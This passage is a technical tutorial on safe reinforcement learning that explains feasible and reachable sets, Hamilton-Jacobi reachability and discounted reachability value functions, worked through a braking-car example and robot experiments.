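# Learning feasible and reachable sets for safe reinforcement learning, and recovering after constraint violations

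## States that are safe now but cannot stay safe

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system, such as a car or a robot arm, by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints, such as requiring that the car not touch a wall or that the arm not hit a person beside it. It is easy to check whether the system satisfies a constraint now, but harder to know whether it can keep satisfying it. For example, a car that has not yet hit a wall may already be too fast and too close for full braking to stop it in time.

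Much of the work on safe control therefore concerns the set of states from which some policy can satisfy the constraint forever. Researchers compute this set or learn it from experience, and let the system perform its task inside it. They switch to a more cautious policy near the set's edge, and look for ways to return the system to the set once it has left.

### The basic terms

A *state* $s$ is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment in enough detail that earlier moments don't matter for what comes next. For a car approaching a wall, distance and speed are enough. An *action* $a$ is what the controller chooses at each time step (here, how hard to brake), and a *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every state. The *dynamics* turn a state and an action into the next state. They are *deterministic* when the same state and action always lead to the same next state.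 *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) assumes deterministic dynamics and calls this reasonable for safe control.

The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is the score for one step. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ adds up the rewards that policy $\pi$ collects from state $s$ onwards. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, so that distant rewards count for less:

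$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r(s_t,a_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value, which is a sum of rewards and does not forbid any state. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate *constraint function* $h$, which assigns a number to each state. A state $s$ violates the constraint when $h(s) > 0$ and satisfies it otherwise.

### Three nested sets

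The states that satisfy the constraint at this moment form the *constraint set*, $S_c=\{s: h(s)\le 0\}$, and all other states form the *failure set*. The *feasible set of a policy* contains the states from which that policy never violates the constraint. The *largest feasible set* contains the states from which at least one policy never does:

$$S_f^\pi=\{s:\ h(s_t)\le 0\ \text{for all}\ t\ge 0\ \text{under}\ \pi\},$$

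$$S_f=\{s:\ \text{for some}\ \pi,\ h(s_t)\le 0\ \text{for all}\ t\ge 0\}.$$

These sets are nested, $S_f^\pi\subseteq S_f\subseteq S_c$. If $\pi$ never violates the constraint from $s$, then at least one policy never does. If some policy never violates it from $s$, then the constraint holds at time zero, which means $h(s)\le 0$.

If a policy satisfies the constraint forever from $s$, it also does so from the next state, so every state in the largest feasible set has an action that leads to another state in the set. A state that satisfies the constraint but lies outside the set has no action that leads into the set, because such an action would make the state feasible. With exact deterministic dynamics, the system can therefore return to the set from such a state only after violating the constraint.

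The terminology can mislead newcomers. Yu and colleagues call the constraint set the "safe set", so a car heading for a wall at motorway speed still counts as "safe" when it is one metre away. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word in the same way, but adds that some safe states inevitably lead to failure. The largest feasible set is called the "viability kernel" in one tradition and the "maximum endlessly feasible region" in another.

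### A car and a wall

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work through an example small enough to solve by hand. A car is heading for a fixed obstacle. Its state is its distance $d$ (m) from the obstacle and its speed $v$ (m/s). Its only action is an acceleration $a$ between −10 and 0 m/s², so it can coast or brake but cannot steer. Time advances in steps of 0.1 s. The constraint is $d\ge 0$, or $h(s)=-d\le 0$. The reward is $-a^2$, which penalises all braking, so the best policy on reward alone never brakes.

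No policy stops the car in less distance than the one that brakes fully from the first moment. A state therefore belongs to the largest feasible set exactly when full braking keeps the car off the obstacle. In continuous time the stopping distance is $v^2/(2\cdot 10)$, so the boundary of the set is the curve

$$d=\frac{v^2}{20},$$

which gives 5 m at 10 m/s and 20 m at 20 m/s.

Other policies have smaller feasible sets. One that always brakes at half strength needs a distance of $v^2/10$ to stop, or 10 m at 10 m/s. A car at 7 m and 10 m/s is therefore in the largest feasible set but not in the half-strength policy's. The feasible set of a policy that never brakes contains only parked cars.

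A policy can also fail to keep a feasible state safe because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Yang and colleagues ran a controller that plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. When its plans were short, the controller braked too late and crashed in some runs that began inside the largest feasible set. With ten-step plans, the controller's feasible set covered almost all of the largest one.

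### The set belongs to a model

The simulated car does not quite obey the formula $d=v^2/20$. At each step the simulation subtracts $0.1\,v$ from the distance, using the speed at the start of the step, and the braking shows up only in the next speed. Under full braking from 10 m/s the speeds run 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and the car covers

$$0.1\times(10+9+8+\dots+1)=5.5\ \text{m}.$$

By the formula, a car at 5.2 m with a speed of 10 m/s stops with 20 cm to spare. In the simulation, full braking brings the distance to 0.0 m after eight steps, with the car still moving at 2 m/s. It reaches −0.2 m on the ninth step and stops at −0.3 m. The state is therefore infeasible in the simulated system, even though it is feasible by the formula that was supposed to describe that system.

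The boundary for the simulated car is $d=v^2/20+v/20$ at whole-number speeds. At speeds in between, the true boundary differs from this curve by little more than a centimetre. The extra term, $v/20$, is the speed times half a time step.

| Speed (m/s) | Boundary in continuous time (m) | Boundary in the simulation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 30 | 45 | 46.5 |

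Yang and colleagues use the continuous-time curve as the boundary of the largest feasible set for their simulated car. The difference between this curve and the simulation's actual boundary does not affect their point. But if someone trained a neural network on the simulation and evaluated it against the curve, states between the two boundaries that the network correctly classified as infeasible would be counted as errors.

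Each boundary is correct for its own dynamics. A shorter time step narrows the gap between them (at 0.01 s the gap at 10 m/s is 5 cm), and weaker braking moves both outwards. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop in continuous time. The constraint $d\ge 0$ is the same in all these cases, but its feasible set depends on the dynamics, the limits on the actions and the time step, so a set learned in a simulator is the feasible set for that simulator.

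Numerical methods add further approximation. Classical algorithms divide the state space into a grid, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) states that at any finite grid resolution the computed set can leave out safe states or include unsafe ones. Even a set computed from a perfect model therefore needs checking.

### Feasible, doomed and violating

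The constraint set and the largest feasible set divide the states into three kinds, which are feasible, violating and doomed. For the simulated car at 10 m/s, states with $d\ge 5.5$ m are feasible and states with $d<0$ are violating. States with $0\le d<5.5$ m are doomed, meaning the car has not yet violated the constraint but will, whatever it does. Checking that $h(s)\le 0$ is not enough to ensure safety because doomed states pass this check. At higher speeds, they take up most of the road in front of the obstacle.

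*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), a paper on the robustness of natural dynamics, gives an iterative procedure for finding states that are safe now but cannot stay safe. The procedure starts with all state-action pairs that do not fail immediately. It deletes every pair that leads to a state with no remaining action, updates the list of states that still have one, and repeats until nothing changes. What remains is the largest feasible set on the chosen grid.

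For the simulated car at 10 m/s, the first round of the same trimming removes distances below 1.0 m, because the car covers that much in the next step however hard it brakes. The second round removes distances below 1.9 m, because the car covers at least another 0.9 m in the following step. Later rounds raise the limit to 2.7, 3.4, 4.0, 4.5, 4.9, 5.2 and 5.4 m, and the tenth raises it to 5.5 m, where it stays. The ninth round removes the car's starting distance of 5.2 m, which matches the simulation, where full braking ends in a violation at the ninth step.

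Each round of trimming looks one step further into the future, so stopping early leaves some states in the set from which failure is unavoidable. Definitions that look only a limited time ahead have the same problem. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* requires that some policy avoid failure for $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $T=8$, that definition would admit the car at 5.2 m. It uses a probability because real systems are noisy, and under strong enough noise there may be no state that is safe forever with certainty. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) keeps the stricter definition, which requires that the system be able to avoid failure at all times with probability one. The weaker definition is reasonable when $T$ is much longer than the time the system needs to stop, but choosing such a $T$ requires knowing that time.

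### Why a cost budget does not mean "never"

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning uses a different formulation, the constrained Markov decision process. It attaches a cost $c(s)$ to each state, typically 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and asks for the policy with the highest expected value among those that keep the expected discounted cost below a budget $\eta$:

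$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t)\Big]\le\eta .$$

Yu and colleagues object that this averages the danger of a single moment over a whole trajectory. A car has to keep its distance from other traffic at every time step, and it can still collide when its average distance is good.

With $\eta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the budget is loose enough to allow a policy that crashes in every run. Suppose that a crash ends the run, so it counts as one violating step. A policy that crashes immediately from one starting state in a hundred, and never from the others, meets the budget. A policy that crashes from every starting state also meets it if each crash comes after at least 459 steps, because $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01. With steps of 0.1 s, such a policy could crash in every run after about 46 seconds. Nothing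 about the task shows whether 0.01 is a sensible threshold. Yu and colleagues note that engineers choose the threshold by intuition and that a suitable value varies from task to task.

Setting the budget to zero is in principle equivalent to constraining every state, because costs are never negative and can sum to zero only if each one is zero. Yang and colleagues accept this equivalence. In practice, if the starting states include any doomed ones with positive probability, every policy has a positive expected cost and the problem has no solution. The formulation doesn't identify the doomed starting states, because finding them amounts to finding the largest feasible set. A cost of 0 or 1 also doesn't show how close a safe state is to violating the constraint. The cost is 0 whether a car is 10 m or 1 cm from the wall, while $h$ is −10 in the first case and −0.01 in the second. Yang and colleagues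 give this as a reason to prefer functions built on $h$ when the constraint is a continuous quantity such as distance.

Cost budgets suit quantities that add up, such as fuel or wear, but they are a poor way to require that something never happens. A budget is easy to turn into a constraint on every state. Yu and colleagues point out that one can treat the remaining budget as part of the state and require it never to fall below zero.

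### From viability theory to reinforcement learning

The question of which states allow a system to obey its constraints forever is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) traces the theory to a 1976 attempt to express mathematically the title of biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. "Chance" became a rule that allows several possible futures from each state, written $x'(t)\in F(x(t))$, where $F(x)$ is the set of directions in which the state may move. "Necessity" became the requirement that $x(t)$ stay in a set $K$ at all times. The intended applications included economies living with scarcity, organisms that must keep their internal conditions stable, and robots avoiding obstacles.

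One of the book's first figures illustrates the difference between doomed and feasible states with two starting points inside $K$. Every possible future from the first point leaves $K$ in finite time, while the second has one future that stays and another that leaves, so survival depends on the choice. The viability kernel is the set of starting points from which at least one future stays in $K$. *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* equates the sets in which a system can always remain with what control theory calls controlled invariant sets.

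A second line of work started from failure. The *backward reachable set* of a target contains the states from which the system can reach that target. When the target is the failure set, the states of interest are those from which the controller cannot prevent entry, which include both the doomed and the violating states. All other states form the largest feasible set. The choice of target matters because reaching a goal and avoiding failure are separate questions. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives the example of a robot that may be unable to reach its goal because obstacles block the path, but can still avoid failure.

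In *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems*, Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry (1999) first found the least restrictive class of controllers that guarantees safety, then optimised performance within that class. In *A game theoretic approach to controller design for hybrid systems*, Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry derived Hamilton–Jacobi equations, partial differential equations from optimal control, whose solutions describe the boundaries of reachable sets. In *On the relation of reachability to minimum cost optimal control*, Lygeros (2002) related reachability to a control problem whose cost is the lowest value that a function of the state takes along a trajectory. With the sign of $h$ used here, this becomes the highest value of $h$, which is the worst violation on the trajectory.

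Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, turned the idea into a widely applicable algorithm and tested it on two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The backward reachable set extends many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, since aircraft only fly forwards. The other aircraft acts as an opponent that steers towards a collision, so a state counts as safe only if the controller can cope with the worst the opponent does. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, treat wind and other disturbances in the same way. (Both papers give the unsafe states values of zero or below, the reverse of the convention used here.)

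Mitchell and colleagues solved their equation on a grid, which takes memory and time that grow exponentially with the number of state variables. They could explore systems with one to three variables interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, has fourteen. Neural networks can avoid the grid, and Yu and colleagues credit work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019 and by Hsu and colleagues in 2021 with bringing reachability to reinforcement learning that needs no model of the dynamics. Those methods learned only the safest policy, which is seldom the useful one, since a car is safest when it stays parked. Yu and colleagues restored the reward and trained the policy to earn it while keeping the worst future value of $h$ at or below zero.

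## The worst future violation as a value function

The feasible set does not show how narrowly a policy avoids a violation, and a learning algorithm needs a number that it can improve gradually. The *reachability value* provides one. For a policy $\pi$, it is the largest value of $h$ on the trajectory that starts at $s$. The optimal reachability value is the smallest such number that any policy can achieve:

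$$V_h^\pi(s)=\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t),\qquad V_h(s)=\min_\pi V_h^\pi(s).$$

The subscript distinguishes these functions from $V^\pi$, the sum of rewards. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum and the minimum an infimum, because a trajectory has no end and there may be infinitely many policies. A policy satisfies the constraint forever exactly when the largest $h$ on its trajectory is at most zero, so its feasible set is the set where $V_h^\pi(s)\le 0$. The largest feasible set is the set where $V_h(s)\le 0$.

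For the simulated car, $h=-d$, so the value is in metres. Full braking from 10 m/s takes 5.5 m, so the optimal value at that speed is $5.5-d$. A car that starts 7 m away stops 1.5 m short of the obstacle, and its optimal value is −1.5. Braking at half strength takes 10.5 m in the simulation, so the half-strength policy has a value of +3.5 from the same state.

### The Bellman equation

Computing $V_h$ from its definition would mean comparing whole trajectories under every policy. A *Bellman equation* relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it, so an algorithm can work one step at a time. To derive it, take a single policy and separate the present from the future:

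$$\max_{t\ge 0}h(s_t)=\max\Big\{h(s_0),\ \max_{t\ge 1}h(s_t)\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum is the reachability value of the next state $s'$, which gives $V_h^\pi(s)=\max\{h(s),V_h^\pi(s')\}$. Now let the controller choose. It picks an action $a$, arrives at $s'$, and can do no better from there than $V_h(s')$, so

$$V_h(s)=\min_a\max\{h(s),V_h(s')\}.$$

The present action cannot change $h(s)$, which depends only on the present state. The minimum therefore applies only to the second term:

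$$V_h(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_a V_h(s')\Big\}.$$

We can check the equation with the doomed car, which starts 5.2 m from the limit at 10 m/s. After one step of full braking, it is 4.2 m away at 9 m/s and still needs 4.5 m to stop, so the next state's value is 0.3. After one step of coasting, it is 4.2 m away at 10 m/s, and the value is 1.3. The minimum is 0.3, which exceeds $h(s)=-5.2$, so the equation gives 0.3. This matches the simulation, in which the car stopped 0.3 m past the limit.

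*Value iteration* starts with $V=h$ and repeatedly replaces $V$ with the right-hand side of the equation. After $k$ rounds, $V$ is the lowest achievable worst violation over the present and the next $k$ steps. For the car at 10 m/s, each round gives the same distance limit as the corresponding round of the trimming procedure, but value iteration also gives the size of the violation or margin.

### Continuous time and a worst-case disturbance

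In continuous time the state changes at a rate $f(s,a)$, so after a short time $\Delta t$ it is about $s+f(s,a)\Delta t$. Subtracting $V_h$ from both sides of the Bellman equation and letting $\Delta t$ shrink gives the *Hamilton–Jacobi inequality*. Up to a final time $T$, it reads

$$0=\max\Big\{h(s)-V_h(s,t),\ \frac{\partial V_h}{\partial t}+\min_a\nabla_s V_h\cdot f(s,a)\Big\},\qquad V_h(s,T)=h(s).$$

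Neither term may be positive, and at least one must be zero. The first term is never positive because the worst violation is at least as large as the present one, so $V_h\ge h$. Requiring the second term not to be positive means that the value does not rise under the best action. Where $V_h>h$, the worst moment lies ahead and the value stays constant along the best trajectory, while where $V_h=h$, the worst moment is now and the value may fall afterwards. If $V_h$ converges as $T$ grows, the time derivative disappears.

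For the continuous-time car, $V_h=v^2/20-d$. The distance $d$ changes at rate $-v$ and the speed $v$ at rate $a$, so the value changes at rate $v+va/10$. This rate is zero under full braking, as the inequality requires. If the car coasts, the value rises at $v$ metres per second.

The gradient $\nabla_s V_h$ doesn't exist at every state. For instance, $V_h$ typically has a kink where two escape routes are equally good. Mathematicians therefore look for a *viscosity solution*, which they test at a kink using smooth functions that touch $V_h$ from above or below.

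Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, give the version with a disturbance $w$, such as wind or a slope, that always acts as harmfully as it can:

$$0=\max\Big\{h-V_h,\ \frac{\partial V_h}{\partial t}+\min_a\max_w\nabla_s V_h\cdot f(s,a,w)\Big\}.$$

In discrete time this becomes $V_h(s)=\max\{h(s),\min_a\max_w V_h(s')\}$. If a downhill slope can cancel up to 2 m/s² of the car's braking, the worst case leaves 8 m/s². The value becomes $v^2/16-d$, and the boundary at 10 m/s moves from 5 m to 6.25 m.

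The result depends on what information the controller and the disturbance can each use. A disturbance that could respond to the controller's future actions would be unrealistically strong, so Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use the standard restriction to *non-anticipative* strategies, which respond only to present and past actions. For tasks with a fixed end time, they show that if the value is negative, the controller has a successful answer to every disturbance strategy, and if it is positive, a single disturbance strategy defeats every controller. A value of exactly zero guarantees neither. Ganai and colleagues note that planning for the worst case can make a controller very cautious. A common alternative is to use the probability of a violation.

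### Why the equation has wrong solutions

A learning algorithm starts from a guess and corrects it, so it matters whether the correct answer is the only one that satisfies the Bellman equation. For discounted sums of rewards it is, because the update is a *contraction*. This means that if the update turns any two functions $V_1$ and $V_2$ into $BV_1$ and $BV_2$, then

$$\|BV_1-BV_2\|_\infty\le\kappa\,\|V_1-V_2\|_\infty\qquad\text{for some fixed }\kappa<1,$$

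where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference at any state. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates lead to it from any starting guess. For discounted rewards, $\kappa=\gamma$.

The reachability update is not a contraction. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, show this with constant functions. If $V$ equals 5 everywhere and $h$ never exceeds 5, then $\max\{h,5\}=5$ and the equation holds at every state. It also holds if $V$ equals 6 everywhere, so the two functions stay 1 apart after any number of updates. The same problem arises for a car parked 3 m from the wall. Its next state is its current state, so the equation becomes $V=\max\{-3,V\}$, and any value from −3 upwards satisfies it.

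Wrong solutions can only overestimate the true value. Let $W$ be any solution, and let the controller always choose the action with the lowest next $W$. Then $W$ never rises along the trajectory. Since $h\le W$ at every state, $h$ never exceeds the starting value $W(s)$, so the true value is at most $W(s)$. An exact solution of the undiscounted equation therefore never labels an infeasible state feasible, but it can label feasible states infeasible, and the constant 5 labels all of them infeasible.

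Value iteration from $V=h$ approaches the solutions from below, so it finds the smallest one, which is correct. But later updates may not correct an estimate that is too high. For example, if an approximation error raises the parked car's value to +1, it stays there. Hirsch and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in continuous time, where the same Hamilton–Jacobi equation has different solutions depending on the function used at the final time. Over a finite horizon, the condition $V_h(s,T)=h(s)$ selects the correct solution, but an infinite horizon has no final time at which to impose it.

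### Two ways of discounting

Discounting can make the update a contraction. The simplest version multiplies the future value by $\gamma$:

$$V(s)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \gamma\min_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

If two guesses at the value function differ by at most $e$, their discounted next-state values differ by at most $\gamma e$, and taking a minimum or a maximum cannot widen the gap. The update is therefore a contraction with $\kappa=\gamma$. Its fixed point is the lowest achievable value of $\max_t\gamma^t h(s_t)$.

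Ganai and colleagues attribute this plain rule to Akametalu and colleagues, in a setting where $h$ is never negative. For a function with both signs, Akametalu and colleagues rejected it. Discounting should make distant moments matter less, but it shrinks a distant $h=-1$ to, say, −0.5, and the maximum then prefers −0.5 to the −1 of the present. They therefore add a bound $L$ on the size of $h$, so that nothing is negative, then discount, and subtract $L$ at the end:

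$$U(s)=\max\Big\{h(s)+L,\ \gamma\min_a U(s')\Big\},\qquad V(s)=U(s)-L.$$

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, mix the present violation with the undiscounted update instead:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

One can read $\gamma$ here as the probability that the episode continues. This update is also a contraction. Ganai and colleagues say it contracts more tightly than the plain rule, but either rule leaves two sufficiently large constant value functions exactly $\gamma$ times as far apart as before, so the worst-case rate is the same.

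A simple chain of states shows what discounting costs. Let $h=-1$ until a violation with $h=+1$ begins $N$ steps ahead, and let the violation be unavoidable and permanent. The true value is +1 for every $N$. Write $V_N$ for the value from Fisac's rule. Once the violation has begun, $V_0=1$. One step earlier, the rule gives

$$V_1=(1-\gamma)(-1)+\gamma\cdot 1=2\gamma-1,$$

and in general $V_N+1=\gamma(V_{N-1}+1)$, so $V_N=2\gamma^N-1$. The shifted rule with $L=1$ gives the same number, because $h+L$ is 0 before the violation and 2 from then on. The plain rule gives $\gamma^N$.

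| Steps until the violation | True value | Fisac's rule and the shifted rule, γ = 0.99 | Plain rule, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 69 | 1 | −0.0003 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 1 | −0.73 | 0.13 |
| 459 | 1 | −0.98 | 0.0099 |
| never | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Under Fisac's rule, the value reaches zero when $\gamma^N=1/2$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the violation. At $\gamma=0.99$, a state is *false-safe* if its violation is 69 or more steps ahead, meaning that the function labels the state feasible although a violation will follow. With steps of 0.1 s, this limit gives about seven seconds of warning. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 extends the limit to 693 steps but slows learning, because the contraction is then guaranteed to halve the error only every 693 rounds instead of every 69.

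Fisac's rule misses milder violations at shorter distances. If $h$ rises only to +0.1 on the same chain, the rule gives $1.1\,\gamma^N-1$, which is negative when the violation is ten or more steps away. The useful horizon therefore depends on $\gamma$ and on how the designer scales $h$ on each side of zero.

For both the shifted rule and Fisac's rule, the discounted value never exceeds the true value, so every state they label infeasible is infeasible. Their only errors are infeasible states labeled feasible. In contrast, the wrong solutions of the undiscounted equation are too pessimistic.

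Akametalu and colleagues offer a correction for the shifted rule. If the worst moment always comes within $\bar N$ steps, accepting only states with $V<-L(1-\gamma^{\bar N})$ is safe. On the chain with $\bar N=200$, this threshold is −0.87, which would also reject a state where $h$ stays at −0.8 forever. As with the limited look-ahead in the previous section, one has to know how far ahead the worst moment can be. They plotted both the cautious and the optimistic boundary for a mass that must keep its position and speed within a box, and the two were closer together at a discount rate of 0.1 than at 0.2.

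### Keeping the sign exact

Akametalu and colleagues had good reason to reject the plain rule, but it has the advantage of never changing the sign of $h$, because the factor $\gamma^t$ is always positive. If a violation is unavoidable, the plain value is positive, however distant the violation is. If the constraint can hold forever, the value is exactly 0, because $\gamma^t h(s_t)$ tends to 0 from below.

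El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, put this approach on a rigorous footing in continuous time. They start from a discounted value that Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021 and develop the theory for reaching a target, adding that the version for avoiding failure follows by the same arguments. With a discount rate $\rho$ and an update interval $\sigma$, the avoidance version is

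$$V(s)=\min_{a(\cdot)}\max\Big\{\max_{0\le r\le\sigma}e^{-\rho r}h(s_r),\ e^{-\rho\sigma}V(s_\sigma)\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum covers the whole interval, so the update also catches a violation that begins and ends between two decisions.

They prove that the update is a contraction with factor $e^{-\rho\sigma}$, that it has a single bounded solution, and that the same function solves the discounted Hamilton–Jacobi inequality

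$$0=\max\Big\{h-V,\ \min_a\nabla V\cdot f-\rho V\Big\}.$$

The paper prints a minimum where, under its own sign convention, the definition of the value requires a maximum. The proofs assume that the dynamics have no disturbance and do not change over time, that nearby states move at similar rates under the same action, that the available actions form a closed and bounded set, and that $h$ is bounded and has no jumps or infinitely steep slopes.

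El-Hajj and colleagues also prove that a version with small time steps converges to the exact solution. They leave open whether a neural network trained with the update converges too, because fitting a network after each update can undo the contraction.

They tested the method on two small systems. In one, a mass can reach its target from every starting state, so there was no boundary to compare. The other has three state variables and models a car that moves at constant speed and must avoid a disc by steering. For the car, the network's boundary lined up well with the one from a conventional grid solver. The paper plots the two boundaries on top of each other but does not count misclassified states.

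The weakness of the plain rule is that all feasible states have the value 0, so any positive error makes a feasible state look infeasible. Accepting values up to 0.01 would tolerate errors up to that size. On the chain, the rule would then miss violations 459 or more steps ahead, though this horizon is still much longer than the 69 steps of Fisac's rule. But no threshold can distinguish a state at the edge of the feasible set from one deep inside it, and a safety filter needs this distinction to intervene before the edge.

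Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, criticise both earlier repairs because the value of Akametalu and colleagues gives the exact set only as the discount rate goes to zero, and Fisac and colleagues did not establish an exact match with the reachable set. Solanki and colleagues replace the maximum with a discounted sum of costs. The resulting value also has the correct sign, and it is 0 at every feasible state.

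### Looking many steps ahead

Another approach keeps the margins and reduces the error by looking further along recorded trajectories. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, do this for a fixed policy. Their update draws a random number of steps $n$, takes the largest $h$ over those steps, and compares it with a final term $b$:

$$V^\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\{h(s_t),\dots,h(s_{t+n-1}),\,b\}\Big].$$

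The probability of $n=k$ is $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, so the average look-ahead is $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, or 100 steps at $\lambda=0.99$. With probability $\delta^n$, the final term is the current estimate $V^\pi(s_{t+n})$. Otherwise it is a constant no higher than any value of $h$, which cannot raise the maximum, so the update depends only on the observed trajectory.

Chen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction whenever $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are below 1, with a factor equal to the average of $\delta^n$. At $\lambda=\delta=0.99$ this factor is about 0.50, compared with 0.99 for Fisac's rule at $\gamma=0.99$. They also prove that the solution approaches the true value as $\lambda$ goes to 1, even if $\delta$ stays fixed. In Fisac's rule, $\gamma$ controls both the accuracy and the contraction.

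The improvement requires long recorded trajectories, because the method has to follow each one further as $\lambda$ approaches 1. The theory assumes trajectories of unlimited length, while the experiments limit the look-ahead to 200 steps. The method also takes no minimum over actions, so it estimates the feasible set of the given policy rather than the largest feasible set.

At any fixed $\lambda$ the value is still at or below the true one, so its errors are again false-safe. On the chain with $\lambda=\delta=0.99$, the solution is

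$$V_N=2\cdot 0.99^N\Big(1+\frac{N}{100}\Big)-1.$$

It is 0.69 when the violation is 69 steps ahead and turns negative at 167 steps. The method more than doubles the horizon in this example but does not remove the limit.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, first in simulation and then on the real machine. The constraint was to stay upright and, in one task, also to avoid thrown balls. They compared the method with Fisac's rule, whose $\gamma$ they raised from 0.9 to 0.99 during training, and with a network trained directly on the outcomes of complete trajectories. The table gives each network's false-safe rate, the share of states with a violation now or later that it labelled feasible.

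| Task | λ-Reachability, λ = 0.99 | Fisac's rule | Trained on complete outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.2% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 6.5% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 6.1% | 60.5% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20.3% | 45.2% | 19.9% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 30.5% | 72.2% | 23.2% |

The differences are large, but in simulation they probably reflect how fast each rule learns more than how accurate it would eventually become. The future values used in training came from a copy of the network that moved 5% of the way towards the current network every ten gradient steps, which amounts to about ten full refreshes over 2,000 gradient steps. A one-step rule carries information about a violation back by roughly one time step per refresh, so Fisac's rule had little time to learn about violations dozens of time steps away. Setting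 $\lambda=0$, which also reduces the new method to one-step updates, gave a false-safe rate of 47.4% on simulated flat ground, almost the same as Fisac's rule.

The comparison on the real robot is harder to interpret because, for those tests, Chen and colleagues trained λ-Reachability with extra loss terms, including one that directly rewards the correct sign, but trained Fisac's rule without them. With $\lambda=0$, the false-safe rate on flat ground was 31.8%, compared with 45.2% for Fisac's rule, although the two had been nearly equal in simulation. The extra terms may account for part of λ-Reachability's advantage.

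On the real robot, the best look-ahead depended on the task. On flat ground, $\lambda=0.5$, which looks only two steps ahead on average, had the lowest false-safe rate at 18.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy readings from the robot's own sensors made its distant future hard to predict. The thrown balls followed smooth paths and were tracked by a motion-capture system. In that task, the long look-ahead had a false-safe rate of 30.5%, compared with 48.4% for $\lambda=0.5$. Chen and colleagues advise matching the average look-ahead to the time that failures usually take to develop.

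## Other functions that mark the feasible set

The reachability value is one of many functions that can mark a feasible set. Yang and colleagues call any function of the state a *feasibility function* if the states where it is at or below zero form such a set, and their tutorial divides these functions into two families. Functions based on *constraint aggregation*, such as the reachability value, condense the whole future of a trajectory into one number. Functions based on a *control invariant set* certify a region that the system can stay in forever, because every state in the region has an action that keeps the system inside it.

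### Adding up violations, or counting the steps to the first one

The *cost value function* of a policy is the discounted sum that a cost budget limits, with $c(s)=1$ at a violating state and 0 elsewhere:

$$F_{\text{sum}}^\pi(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t),\qquad F_{\text{sum}}^\pi(s)=c(s)+\gamma F_{\text{sum}}^\pi(s').$$

A budget limits the average of this sum over the starting states, whereas a feasibility function must assess each state separately. The sum is zero exactly at the states from which $\pi$ never violates the constraint. Its recursion is a contraction, like the one for rewards, so any algorithm that learns a value function can also learn this sum.

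In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) add up the sizes of the violations instead of counting them. They prefer a sum to a maximum because the sum also reflects improvements in the smaller violations. Suppose a policy exceeds a limit by 3 m once and by 2 m twice. If training removes the two smaller violations, the undiscounted sum falls from 7 to 3, while the reachability value, which is the maximum, stays at 3.

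Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the *constraint decay function*, which depends only on the number of steps $N$ until the first violation:

$$F_{\text{dec}}^\pi(s)=\gamma^{N},\qquad F_{\text{dec}}^\pi(s)=c(s)+(1-c(s))\,\gamma F_{\text{dec}}^\pi(s').$$

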